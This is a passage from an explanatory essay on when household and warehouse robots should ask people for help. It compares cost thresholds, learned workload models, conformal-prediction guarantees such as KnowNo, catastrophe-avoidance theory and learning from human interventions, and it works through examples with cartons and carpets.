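Some answers apply only once. Whether this damp carton will hold tells the robot little about the next one. But if the owner says the robot may cross the carpet with dusty wheels, that permission could cover every later errand to the heater. Suppose it covers n errands in all, and that without asking the robot would do the same thing each time. The question cost is then spread over n errands, and the robot should ask when

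c / (n(H − B)) < p < 1 − c / (nB)

When H is 15 and c is 6, the robot should never ask if the answer covers only one errand. If the answer covers ten, it should ask whenever p is between 12% and 94%. A robot can therefore be right to ask often in its first week in a house, about things that would not be worth a question in its last. In *PACT*, simulated household robots that learned when to ask from rewards and penalties often showed a similar pattern, asking more at the start and less as they built up a history with the person.

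The argument is weaker if the robot would learn the owner's wishes without asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also counts a user's correction after a wrong action as information. Suppose the owner is at home and would object the first time the robot dirtied the carpet. The robot then knows the owner's wishes from the second errand on, whether it asks or crosses. The two choices differ only on the first errand, so asking is again better than acting only when p is above c/(H − B), however many errands follow. If the harm is mild and the question would be disruptive, the robot should cross once and see whether anyone objects, unless it is nearly sure that someone will. If it has oil on its wheels, it should ask, because the first mistake would do too much damage. Later errands strengthen the case for asking over acting mainly where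 complaints would come late or not at all, for example when the owner is away and doesn't see the dirt until after ten errands.

### Learning how bad a harm is

The formulas need values for H, c and p. One way to get H is to ask people about a sample of situations before the robot starts work. In Anand and Saisubramanian's version, called adaptive feedback selection, the robot has a fixed budget for questions, which can take several formats.

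The feedback formats differ in how much information they give the robot and how much work they require from the person. The person can approve or reject an action, and may also say how severe the side effect would be. They can also watch the robot and correct it, with or without a severity label, pick the safer of two actions, or demonstrate a safe one. The robot can also track where the person is looking. For each format f, the robot starts with a cost C(f) and a probability ψ(f) that the person will respond in that format.

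It then repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. It groups similar situations, such as those with a vase on carpet and those with a vase on a hard floor.
2. It picks situations to ask about from every group, taking more from groups where the latest answers differed most from what it had predicted.
3. It chooses a format and asks.
4. It trains a classifier on all the answers so far, which predicts whether each action causes no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. These become penalties of 0, 5 and 10 in its planning.

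For the third step, let V_f be how much the robot learned the last time it received feedback in format f, n_f the number of times it has received that format, t the number of rounds so far, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. As the text describes it, the robot should choose the format with the highest

ψ(f) · V_f / C(f) + √( log t / (n_f + ε) )

The first part favours formats that are informative, likely to get a response and cheap. The second gives a bonus to formats the robot has rarely tried. (The paper prints V_f below the line. That would favour the least informative formats, so it is presumably a slip.)

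Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulations. In three, a robot crossed a city with grass and puddles, reached a goal past vases, or pushed a box over hazard zones. In the fourth, the Atari game Freeway, a chicken crossed a road. The method kept side-effect penalties as low as the alternatives did, or lower. The alternatives included always using the format that took the least effort, always using the one the person was most likely to provide, and choosing situations at random. Corrections worked best of the single formats but require someone to watch the robot constantly. The better order of formats varied by simulation. With a small feedback budget, demonstrations worked better before corrections in box pushing but after them in the vase simulation.

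The paper concludes that the method does not substantially affect task performance, which is hard to reconcile with the vase results. The average task cost there was 63.0, against 36.0 for a robot that ignored the vases. Most of that increase came from sparing the vases, since even a robot given the true penalties in advance had a task cost of 54.5. In box pushing, where the robot could avoid all harm by wrapping the box, the cost rose only from 39.8 to 46.2. In Freeway, the cost fell sharply because being hit by cars also delays the chicken.

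Adaptive feedback selection only partly follows the decision-theoretic rule. The robot seeks the most information per unit of effort, even when that information is useless. For example, it can learn a lot about vases in a room it never needs to enter. It also keeps asking until its budget runs out, rather than stopping when the next question isn't worth asking. The simulated people answer accurately and immediately, and the robot is given in advance how much effort each type of feedback takes and how likely people are to respond.

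### Learning what a question costs

In *To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024), Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues estimated the cost of a question from data. They built a robot arm that picks up bites of food for people who cannot feed themselves. It can skewer a bite in six ways, which differ in fork angle and rotation, and it can ask the person which to use. A soft slice of banana, for example, needs a tilted fork.

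An online study measured how much work it takes to answer a robot's questions. The participants were 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists simulating such limitations, and 89 people without them. They answered questions while doing nothing else, adding numbers, or transcribing a video. The questions ranged from naming a food to explaining why the robot had failed to pick it up. After each one, participants rated how demanding, hurried and effortful it had been. The researchers used these ratings to fit a linear model that predicts a person's workload from the recent questions, their type and difficulty, and what else the person is doing.

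The robot then asks when

G > w · predicted workload

where w is a tuned weight. G is an optimistic estimate of the second-best way of skewering the bite minus a pessimistic estimate of the best. A large G means that the robot's first choice could easily be wrong.

In a trial with a real robot arm, 19 people each received plates of banana, carrot and cantaloupe. On average, the robot picked up 2.00 of the 3 foods per plate when it never asked questions, 2.68 when it always asked, and 2.53 when it asked selectively. The selective robot asked 1.74 questions per plate instead of 3, mostly about the banana, and raised participants' reported workload about half as much as the robot that always asked. That is a good tradeoff for most people. But only one of the 19 had a mobility limitation, and that person reported little workload from any of the methods, perhaps because they often ask for help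 in daily life.

In Banerjee and colleagues' simulations, the robot's performance depended heavily on c. With a workload model fitted to people without limitations, the robot asked about 87% of foods and had an average success score of 0.67. With the model fitted to people with limitations and the therapists, which predicted more strain, it asked about 33% of foods and scored 0.34, barely above the 0.29 of a robot that never asked. A robot that always asked scored 0.73. On the researchers' combined measure of success and workload, always asking did about as well as asking selectively in both cases, and better when they gave success more weight. Each figure averages only three runs, so small differences mean little. Still, a moderate error in the predicted workload could make an otherwise helpful robot drop food repeatedly.

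Timing also affects c. Horvitz found that users wanted LookOut to wait longer before offering help when an email was long than when it was short. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* sets the question cost high just after the robot asks a question, then lowers it steadily to a minimum.

Banerjee and colleagues' rule does not include H. The worst result it covers is a missed bite, which is a task failure. A robot that might also drip soup on someone's shirt would need another term for the spill.

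### Scores that count all errors alike

Researchers also need a way to judge whether a robot asks well. *PACT* defines clarification utility as accuracy divided by one plus the number of questions per step, which determines how many mistakes a question must prevent to improve the score. If a robot that never asks is right a fraction *a* of the time, asking *r* questions per step raises its score only if its accuracy rises above *a*(1 + *r*). Each question must then prevent more than *a* mistakes on average. If the robot is already right 98% of the time, nearly every question has to prevent a mistake.

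That is far too strict for the glassware. In the invented warehouse from earlier, 20 of 1,000 cartons are too weak to lift. Using the values above, crushing a carton is 190 worse than leaving it, and asking a question carries a penalty of 2.

| Robot | Questions | Cartons crushed | Clarification utility | Cost of errors and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 20 | 0.98 | 3,800 |
| Asks at a high damp score | 20 | 10 | 0.97 | 1,940 |
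| Asks at a low damp score | 116 | 2 | 0.89 | 612 |

The two measures rank the robots in opposite orders. Measured by cost, a question about glassware is worth asking if the chance that it prevents a crushed carton is greater than 1 in 95. *PACT* acknowledges that it assigns every question the same cost and suggests varying this in future, but the warehouse ranking would stay wrong until mistakes were also assigned different costs.

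*PACT*'s methods for training robots are more flexible than the score. In one, the robot asks when its estimated need for help exceeds c_ask/c_err, the cost of a question divided by the cost of an error, which is close to the lower threshold above. A designer could set c_err high for glassware. The main method, based on trial and error, gives a reward of 1 for rightly not asking, 1 − c for a needed question, −c for a needless one and −1 for a missed one. If q is the chance that the robot would go wrong without help, then for a single decision the expected reward is q − c for asking and 1 − 2q for not asking, so the robot should ask when q is above (1 + c)/3. Even if c were 0, it would ask only when it had more than a one in three chance of being wrong, so it would lift many weak cartons of glassware without asking.

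*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) instead scores robots by the losses their decisions incur. The system decides whether to carry out, question or refuse an instruction, using a table of losses that the operator sets. The loss is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 1 for asking about a clear one and 2 for asking about an unsafe one. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, it follows that the robot should carry it out when the chance of its being unsafe is below 1 in 19, refuse when that chance is above 60%, and otherwise ask. If the operator raises the loss for carrying out an unsafe instruction, the robot asks more often but doesn't refuse more often, as with H above.

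Derner tested this on written instructions with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. On household instructions, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler methods. One of those methods listed the losses in the prompt and left the model to work out which action had the lowest loss, so stating the losses was less effective than calculating with them. CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In two unfamiliar settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot, its loss was significantly lower in only half of the comparisons, but never significantly higher.

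### When the probability and the harm are unknown

The most serious objection to the rule is that a robot's estimates of p and H are worst for the harms its model leaves out. If the model doesn't include the varnish on the floor, the robot calculates zero expected harm to the varnish and scratches it without asking. Horvitz trained LookOut on about 1,000 emails, sorted by whether they called for a calendar. Derner fitted CATWAY to 432 labelled instructions and defined "unsafe" mainly by written safety rules. Nobody has comparable examples of a kind of damage that nobody has thought of.

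A robot can't rely on a language model's stated confidence to decide when to ask, at least with the models tested so far. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) had six openly available models diagnose why a simulated robot arm had failed, then either act on the diagnosis or ask a person. A correct repair carried a penalty of 1, a wrong one added 10, and a question carried a penalty of 3. With those penalties, and a person who is right 80% of the time, a model should ask if its diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. That threshold rises to 82% if the penalty for a question is 1, and if the penalty is 10 the model should never ask. How often the models asked did not track this penalty, even when it changed fourfold, and their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Some changed their answers when the options were reordered. Pathak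 and Krishna recommend using each model's measured accuracy instead, which works for failures someone has already tested but not for new harms.

Defenders of the rule can reply that rough figures are often enough. With the glassware and the nearby supervisor, the robot should ask at any p from about 1% to 80%, so it has little need to tell 5% from 50%. It doesn't need an exact H either. If p is 10%, asking beats acting whenever H is above 30, so a robot that only knows the contents are worth between 50 and 5,000 can tell that asking is better than acting. Where the range for asking is narrow, mistakes tend to be small. With the towels and the nearby supervisor, a robot that puts p anywhere from 20% to 60% can't tell whether to act or ask, but it loses at most 1 by choosing wrongly at either end of that range.

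The robot can sometimes do without probabilities. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures the value of a fact by minimax regret, the worst-case comparison that Zhang and colleagues use to choose questions. If the same plan is best whether or not the fact holds, the robot has no reason to ask about it. In one of the paper's examples, a rise in the price of glucose syrup lowers a manufacturer's profit but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so the agent doesn't need to know about it. A rise in the price of maltose changes the best recipe, so it is worth asking about. Similarly, if the bare-floor route to the heater is as quick as the route over the carpet, the robot can take it without estimating how much the owner minds dirt.

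Rough bounds on p stop working when the harm is very large and very unlikely. If an action might start a fire, with H at 20,000, and a question costs 2, the robot should ask once p is above about 0.01%. No household robot can tell a probability of 0.001% from one of 0.1%, yet it should act at the first and ask at the second. Any house also has many such remote risks, and a robot that asked about all of them would never finish anything. A version of CATWAY had a mild form of this problem. It estimated probabilities only by asking the language model the same question ten times and counting the votes. In two of the six model configurations, even ten votes out of ten for "clear" left a little probability on the other possibilities. Multiplied by the large loss for an unsafe action, that was enough to make the system question every clear instruction. Derner fixed this by adding the model's graded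 ratings of risk and ambiguity, but this required labelled examples to show how far to trust those ratings.

Bounds don't help with a harm the robot has not identified. To calculate regret, the robot has to compare its best plan if the varnish scratches with its best plan if it doesn't, and it can't make that comparison if its model doesn't include the varnish.

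## Ask when the situation is too uncertain or unfamiliar for a guarantee

A robot often lacks a reliable estimate of the probability of harm, which it needs to weigh possible harm against the trouble of asking. Under a third rule, the designer instead limits how often the robot may go wrong, and the robot acts alone only when it can stay within that limit. It asks if more than one plan still looks plausible or if the situation is unlike any it has dealt with before. This rule is attractive because it can provide a guarantee that holds even when the robot's confidence is far from accurate, but each available guarantee depends on conditions that a house or warehouse may not meet.

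### How past cases set the cutoff

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. The model lists four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.

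Language models are often confident and wrong, so KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that checks the model's record on past cases. A person marks the right option in each past case, and the case gets the score

s = 1 − (the model's confidence in the right option).

A high score means the model thought the right option unlikely. Suppose there are N past cases and the designer allows an error rate of ε. The robot sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes as its cutoff, q, the score in position

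k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

In a new case, the robot keeps every option that the model has a confidence of at least 1 − q in. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

With 19 past cases and a 10% error allowance, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cutoff is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps any option with a confidence of 0.30 or more. If the planner on the heater errand gives 0.58 to crossing the carpet and 0.34 to the bare floor, both routes remain and the robot asks. If it gives 0.85 to the bare floor, the robot goes that way without asking.

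If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of 20 positions among them. In 18 of those positions, the score is no higher than the cutoff, so the right option stays in the set at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor. A poor model gives right options low confidence, which raises the cutoff, leaves more options in the set and makes the robot ask more often.

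The 90% is an average over possible batches of past cases, and a designer gets only one batch. With 19 cases, there is about a 42% chance that the true rate is below 90%, and a 1% chance that it is below 70%. With 400 cases, there is a 1% chance that it is below about 86%. Ren and colleagues use 400 cases and tighten the allowance until they can be 99% sure of meeting their target. Labelling those cases took them an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones.

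Longer tasks need a further adjustment. A robot that is right at 95% of its steps might complete a ten-step task without error 95% of the time if its errors all fall in the same few runs, but only 50% of the time if no run contains more than one error. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that reliable confidence at each step does not add up to reliable confidence in the whole task, and they found that errors at different steps were linked in real runs of software agents. KnowNo avoids the problem by giving each past task a single score, taken from the step at which the model had least confidence in the right option.

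### The KnowNo experiments and what followed

In one 2023 experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food to suit a simulated person whose preferences it only partly knew. In another, a mobile robot worked at an office kitchen counter. One of its instructions was to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there were two bowls, one plastic and one metal. The metal one could have damaged the microwave or started a fire. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds up the model's raw confidence scores, from highest to lowest, until the total passes a chosen threshold. The researchers tuned it to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo did.

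| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo hit its target for choosing plans both times, but it asked often, with at least one question in 92% of sorting trials. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, against a target of 85%, because the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. When Ren and colleagues swapped in GPT-3.5, which tends to favour the letters D and E, the rate of right plans stayed at 87%, but the share of cases with a question rose to 86%.

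Later work reduced how often the robot has to ask. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trained a small language model with a penalty for leaving a wrong option in the set beside the right one. In simulated grid rooms, with a target of 95%, the untrained model had to ask at every step. Ordinary training on the tasks brought this down to 12.7% of steps, and adding the penalty brought it down to 9.7%, so most of the reduction came from having a better planner. The penalty also raised the share of missions completed without any question from 41.2% to 49.8%. It helped less when the target was stricter, reducing questions only from 14.4% of steps to 13.3% at 96%.

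Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their robot generates several candidate movements and uses a learned model to predict where each would lead. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes the predicted outcomes and judges which fit the instruction. It can also choose "none of the above". The robot then uses conformal prediction to narrow the options. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and learns from the correction. In ambiguous situations, this did 30% better than earlier methods that relied on the model's uncorrected confidence. The method could also suit the damp carton, because the robot could reject every available grip if it predicted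 that each would crush a side and the model counted that as a failure.

### A limit on errors is not a limit on harm

KnowNo guarantees that the option someone labelled as right will usually stay in the set. Whether this protects the carpet depends on the labels. If the people who labelled the past cases marked "cross with dirty wheels" as wrong, the guarantee covers dirty carpets. If they only considered whether the robot would reach the heater, the robot can dirty the carpet every time and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee does not cover a harm that none of the listed options reflects. The method also counts all errors equally, so unlike the cost thresholds, it does not become more cautious when the carton holds glassware.

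A robot can also meet its average error limit and still fail in the cases that matter. In the invented warehouse, 20 of 1,000 cartons are too weak to lift. Suppose the planner is 99% confident in "lift" for every carton. Lifting is right for 98% of cartons, so with an error allowance of 5%, the cutoff will almost certainly be 0.01. "Lift" will then be the only option left every time, so the robot will never ask and will crush all 20 weak cartons, even though its 2% error rate is within the limit.

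A designer can reduce this problem by calibrating separately on the risky cases. In the same warehouse, a sensitive damp detector flagged 116 cartons, 18 of them weak. Lifting all of them would be wrong about 16% of the time, so a robot with a 5% error limit on flagged cartons would have to ask about some. But each group needs its own labelled cases, and a strict limit needs many, because the formula for k gives a usable cutoff only if ε is at least 1/(N + 1). A 1% limit therefore takes at least 99 labelled damp cartons, and a limit of one in a thousand takes 999. With fewer cases, the robot has to keep every option and ask every time.

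In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) instead limit how often the whole task fails. Their robot turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A trained predictor estimates how far each movement would differ from an expert's, and the robot asks the expert for the movement if the estimate is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers run the robot on a set of test tasks with each candidate value and count the failures. A candidate passes only if a count that low would be very unlikely for a robot whose true failure rate was at the limit. They then pick the passing candidate that led to the fewest requests for help.

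The test is demanding. With 100 tasks, ten candidate thresholds, a 10% limit and 95% confidence overall, a threshold passes only if the robot fails at most two tasks. In simulations with three robot models and four sets of tasks, the method raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over a similar robot that never asked, and met its target in most settings.

Liu and colleagues count only task failures, but if a designer counted a crushed carton as a failed task, the limit would apply to that harm too. This seems the most promising fix for known kinds of damage. In the example above, it would require 1,000 runs, because each candidate would have to start from the same 100 arrangements of cartons, so it is practical mainly in a simulator that models weak cardboard. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) also applies conformal methods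 to safety, using occasional feedback from people.

All these guarantees require new cases to resemble the old ones. If a warehouse labelled its cartons in a dry summer, the guarantee doesn't apply in a wet winter. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes a robot's observations as more like a time series, whose statistics drift, and notes that this invalidates the standard method. The robot's own actions add to the problem because they affect what it sees next.

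One remedy is for the robot to keep adjusting its uncertainty estimate while it works. In an example from *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), a robot has learned from an expert who wipes away a line drawing with straight strokes. The expert then switches to a zigzag. When feedback stops matching its predictions, the robot raises its uncertainty estimate and asks for help more often. Because it adjusts only after feedback reveals the change, this method is better suited to side effects that can be reversed, such as dust on a carpet, than to irreversible ones, such as a broken vase.

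Some shifts are harmless. Wang and colleagues moved their trained planner to a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, and kept the old cutoff. Over 80 missions, it still produced correct plans 98.1% of the time, against a target of 95%. This result is encouraging, but it was not mathematically guaranteed, and the new missions were the same four types as the old ones.

### Why a robot that rarely asks can be almost sure to fail

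A fixed error rate offers little protection if a single error can do irreparable harm and the robot works for years. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this case in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They define "catastrophe" as any irreparable harm, including fairly small harms such as crashing a robotic vehicle. At each step, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the agent what they would do.

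Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through T steps is the product

μ(x₁, a₁) × μ(x₂, a₂) × … × μ(x_T, a_T).

When the results of each step are multiplied, good steps can't make up for bad ones as they can in most learning theory, which adds the results. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step looks excellent on average, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely.

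The agent's regret is how much more likely it is than the mentor to cause a catastrophe, calculated as the mentor's product minus its own. The total regret has to approach zero, which is much harder than getting the average regret per step to approach zero. The agent also never observes μ, since it can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so it can learn only from the mentor.

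To learn anything from an answer, the agent must be able to apply it to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization. Under this assumption, if the mentor would take action a′ in situation x′, then taking a′ in a nearby situation x is at most L × (the distance between x and x′) worse than doing what the mentor would do in x, where L is a fixed number. For example, if the owner lets the robot cross the carpet with slightly dusty wheels, crossing with slightly dustier wheels can't be much worse than what the owner would have the robot do in that case.

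Even with this assumption, an agent whose rate of questions falls towards zero can provably do arbitrarily badly. In the worst case, its regret approaches 1 as the number of steps grows, which means the agent is almost sure to cause a catastrophe that a mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof places all situations on a line and divides the line into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The safe action is chosen at random for each section, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the next. An agent that rarely asks therefore has to guess in most sections, and the small risks add up.

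In an example with a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it learns about at most 1,000 sections and must guess in the other 9,000, where it spends about 900,000 steps. About half of its actions there are wrong, and its chance of getting through all 450,000 wrong actions is roughly 1 in 77,000.

### Act where it is familiar, ask where it is not

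The construction works because the mentor's behaviour follows no pattern from one section to the next. People are usually more consistent. The supervisor may leave any carton whose damp score is above some level, and a few answers will show roughly where that level is. Learning theorists measure the variety in a class of rules by its VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of situations for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. The class of damp-score rules has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule leaves one carton and lifts a damper one.

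Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's rule comes from a known class with finite VC dimension, and situations are spread out rather than picked by an opponent to trip the agent up, an agent can bring both its total regret and its rate of questions towards zero. A stricter condition on the class, finite Littlestone dimension, allows situations picked by an opponent as well. Slightly simplified, the agent does the following at each step:

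1. It keeps a list of rules the mentor might be following, with a weight for each.
2. With a small probability it asks the mentor at random, and reduces the weight of every rule that predicted a different action.
3. Otherwise it picks a rule, favouring those with more weight, and sees which action the rule proposes.
4. It looks for the most similar situation on record in which the mentor took that action. If one is close enough, it acts. If not, it asks and records the answer.

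Suppose a rule proposes crossing the carpet and the robot's wheels are dusty. If the owner has let it cross with similar dust before, it crosses. If the wheels are oily, the situation is too different from any recorded "yes", so it asks. An earlier "no" with oily wheels would not make the situation familiar, because the robot compares it only with situations in which the mentor (here, the owner) took the proposed action.

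The weights keep mistakes rare and the similarity check keeps each one small, so the total risk is at most the number of mistakes times the most harm one mistake can do. This guarantee covers the robot's whole working life. A robot that will take more steps has to start with a stricter standard of similarity, but it asks about a smaller share of its actions over that longer life.

A robot could reasonably use both this similarity check and KnowNo, because each can catch a problem the other misses. In a strange house, a planner may be fully confident in one option. With KnowNo alone, the robot will then act on it, while the similarity check will make it ask. In a kitchen the robot knows well, the similarity check may not prompt a question, but KnowNo will if the robot has no idea which of three cups someone wants.

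### When one mistake changes everything after it

The 2024 result covers only avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that must also do their job well, in a world where one action can permanently change what is possible later. The paper illustrates the difficulty with an agent that must choose between two untried actions without knowing which leads to permanently high rewards and which to permanently low ones.

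Some earlier work avoided the difficulty by judging an agent only on how well it did from its current state. An agent that had ruined everything then counted as a success, because no later action could make a difference. The 2025 paper instead compares the rewards that the mentor and the agent collect from the same starting point. It proves that the average gap in reward per step and the rate at which the agent asks questions both approach zero.

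The proof splits the gap between the agent's reward and the mentor's into the loss from reaching worse situations and the loss from choosing worse actions in the situations the agent does reach. An agent that is nearly as good as the mentor at avoiding irreparable errors can't drift far from the situations the mentor would reach. If R is a limit on the agent's total regret for such errors, then over T steps it falls short of the mentor's reward by at most (T + 1) × R. The average shortfall per step is at most about R, which approaches zero.

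Plaut and colleagues admit that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The number of questions grows roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension and a million steps, and ignoring constant factors, the agent asks about 3% of the time. With ten dimensions, which is modest for a carton with a size, a weight, a damp patch and some contents, it asks more than half the time. To get below 10% it would need more than 10²² steps. The agent starts with no knowledge and has to cover the whole space of situations with questions, so the paper suggests giving it a stock of past cases first. That could reduce the questions considerably, but the authors leave it for future work.

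### A good mentor and a sound measure of similarity

The theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so they guarantee nothing better than the mentor's record. A supervisor who lifts weak cartons will produce a robot that lifts weak cartons. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if nobody qualifies, it may be better not to use the machine. The mentor can be imperfect but must follow a fixed rule. An owner who allows dusty wheels on Monday and forbids them on Tuesday breaks this assumption. KnowNo has a similar weakness, since its guarantee requires the person to choose the right option whenever it is offered.

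The measure of similarity may be harder to get right. A carton of glassware can look identical to a carton of towels. A robot that knows the towels and compares only pictures will treat the glassware as familiar and lift it. The 2025 paper discusses a related case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 millimetres. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres are almost the same size, but they should not count as similar because their risks are so different.

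Plaut and colleagues reply that the robot only has to measure how far the present situation is from the nearest relevant one on record, which demands less than a full description of what makes situations alike. But the theorem requires the robot to measure this distance perfectly, and they acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is a major open problem. The algorithm also assumes that the robot can observe the situation completely, which rules out closed cartons with unknown contents.

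Designers cannot simply drop the assumption about similarity, because the 2024 paper proves that without it, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor's rule is learnable. A more practical response would be to give the robot the information its camera misses, for example by having it read the carton's label before it judges whether the case is familiar.

### Learning which states the robot cannot leave

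Under the theorems, a robot asks for help in any unfamiliar situation, although many are harmless. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) have a robot learn which states it cannot get out of. Their method, PAINT, is for robots that learn by trial and error, which normally need someone nearby to help when they get stuck. A simulated arm might knock a mug out of reach and be unable to continue practising.

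Xie and colleagues call such a state irreversible because the robot cannot undo it alone. If an effect instead counts as reversible when someone can undo it without too much effort or expense, a mug that a person can pick up is reversible and a smashed mug is not. With PAINT, the robot calls for help once it judges that it is probably already stuck, which is later than the paper's title might suggest. It learns to avoid such states through a penalty.

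When a person comes to reset the scene, they also label some of the robot's recent states as reversible or irreversible. They need only a few labels, because every state after an irreversible one is irreversible too, and every state before a reversible one is reversible. The person can start in the middle of the run and keep halving the part that contains the change. A run of 1,000 steps takes about ten labels instead of 1,000. The robot uses the labels in two ways:

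- It trains a classifier to estimate the chance that a state is reversible, and calls for help when the estimate falls below 0.5.
- It replaces the reward for entering an irreversible state with one lower than any reward the task can give, so that it learns to stay away.

In simulation, the robot needed about 80 resets to learn to place a mug on a table and 124 to learn to insert a peg, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many resets on such tasks. The person supplied 1,021 labels for the mug task and 2,083 for the peg task. In a maze with trenches, 3,260 labels were enough for 200,000 states. The classifier also marked many harmless places in the maze as traps, but avoiding them did not hinder the robot because they were away from the route to the goal.

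Asking after a vase has broken is too late to prevent the damage, so a designer could apply the classifier to the state the robot expects to reach next and have it ask before taking the step. If the damage would be serious, the robot should ask even when the chance of trouble is well below one half. But it would still have to learn what irreversible states look like, and PAINT's robot learns this by entering them many times. That is acceptable in a simulator, where breaking a vase does no harm. Xie and colleagues did not test the method on a real robot, and a robot trained in a simulator can learn only about the kinds of damage the simulator includes.

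## Act under supervision and learn from interruptions

Under the fourth rule, the robot acts while a person watches, and learns from each interruption. The main argument for the rule is that people notice harms the robot wouldn't ask about. A robot that hasn't learned that wheels can mark a carpet won't ask before crossing one, but its owner can see the track and tell it to stop. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about robot waiters. A robot that has misheard an order can't ask for help because it hasn't detected the mistake, but the customer notices as soon as the wrong drink arrives.

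The rule may also save the owner effort. Answering a question takes time even when the answer is yes, but an owner who is content with the robot's work can leave it alone. The owner also doesn't have to list every concern in advance. Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2025) say in *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* that making such a list can be difficult for users of home robots.

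### What an interruption teaches

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, set out what a robot can infer when a person takes over. They assume that the person regards some actions as good enough, leaves the robot alone while it sticks to those, takes over as soon as it doesn't, and steers it back to safety. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, has the robot learn a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The robot always chooses the action with the lowest cost. Each run with an interruption puts three constraints on Q, where β is a fixed threshold:

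- The actions that the person let pass were good enough, so Q(s, a) ≤ β.
- The last few actions before the interruption were bad, so Q(s, a) > β.
- While in control, the person chose well, so Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′), where a is what the person did and a′ is any other action.

The robot usually can't satisfy every constraint exactly, so each violation adds a penalty equal to its size. Suppose β is 0 and the robot has given a cost of −0.4 to an action it took just before a stop. The penalty is 0.4, and the robot reduces it by raising that cost. After each run, the robot adds the new data to all the old data and refits Q.

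Silence is only weak approval in this scheme. It suggests that an action isn't bad enough to reach the threshold for interrupting, but not that the action is the best one. An owner who lets the robot cross the hall close to the wall may still prefer it to keep to the middle.

The designer has to decide how many actions before the interruption to blame. Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car learning to drive around a track and blamed the last 15 steps, or about 3 metres of driving. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) also models when people step in, so the robot can learn from periods when nobody did.

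An older method, HG-DAgger, uses only the third constraint, so the robot learns just by copying the person's corrections. Spencer and colleagues prove that such a robot can become nearly as good as the person at recovering from trouble but remain arbitrarily bad at avoiding it. A home robot trained this way might back off the carpet correctly every time and still drive onto it on the next errand. They also prove that, in theory, a robot can learn to avoid trouble from emergency stops alone, without being shown what to do instead.

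On the real car, HG-DAgger needed 223 samples of human control to learn to take a sharp corner without collisions, and Expert Intervention Learning needed 311. But the HG-DAgger car steered much more jerkily, scoring 0.0217 for jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human driver. It learned to weave because most of its examples were swerves away from walls. A car that learned only from 24 complete human drives never took the corner reliably. A single expert, told to be as consistent as possible, supervised all the training, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work with an ordinary owner.

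### Pushes, and two interruptions on the carpet

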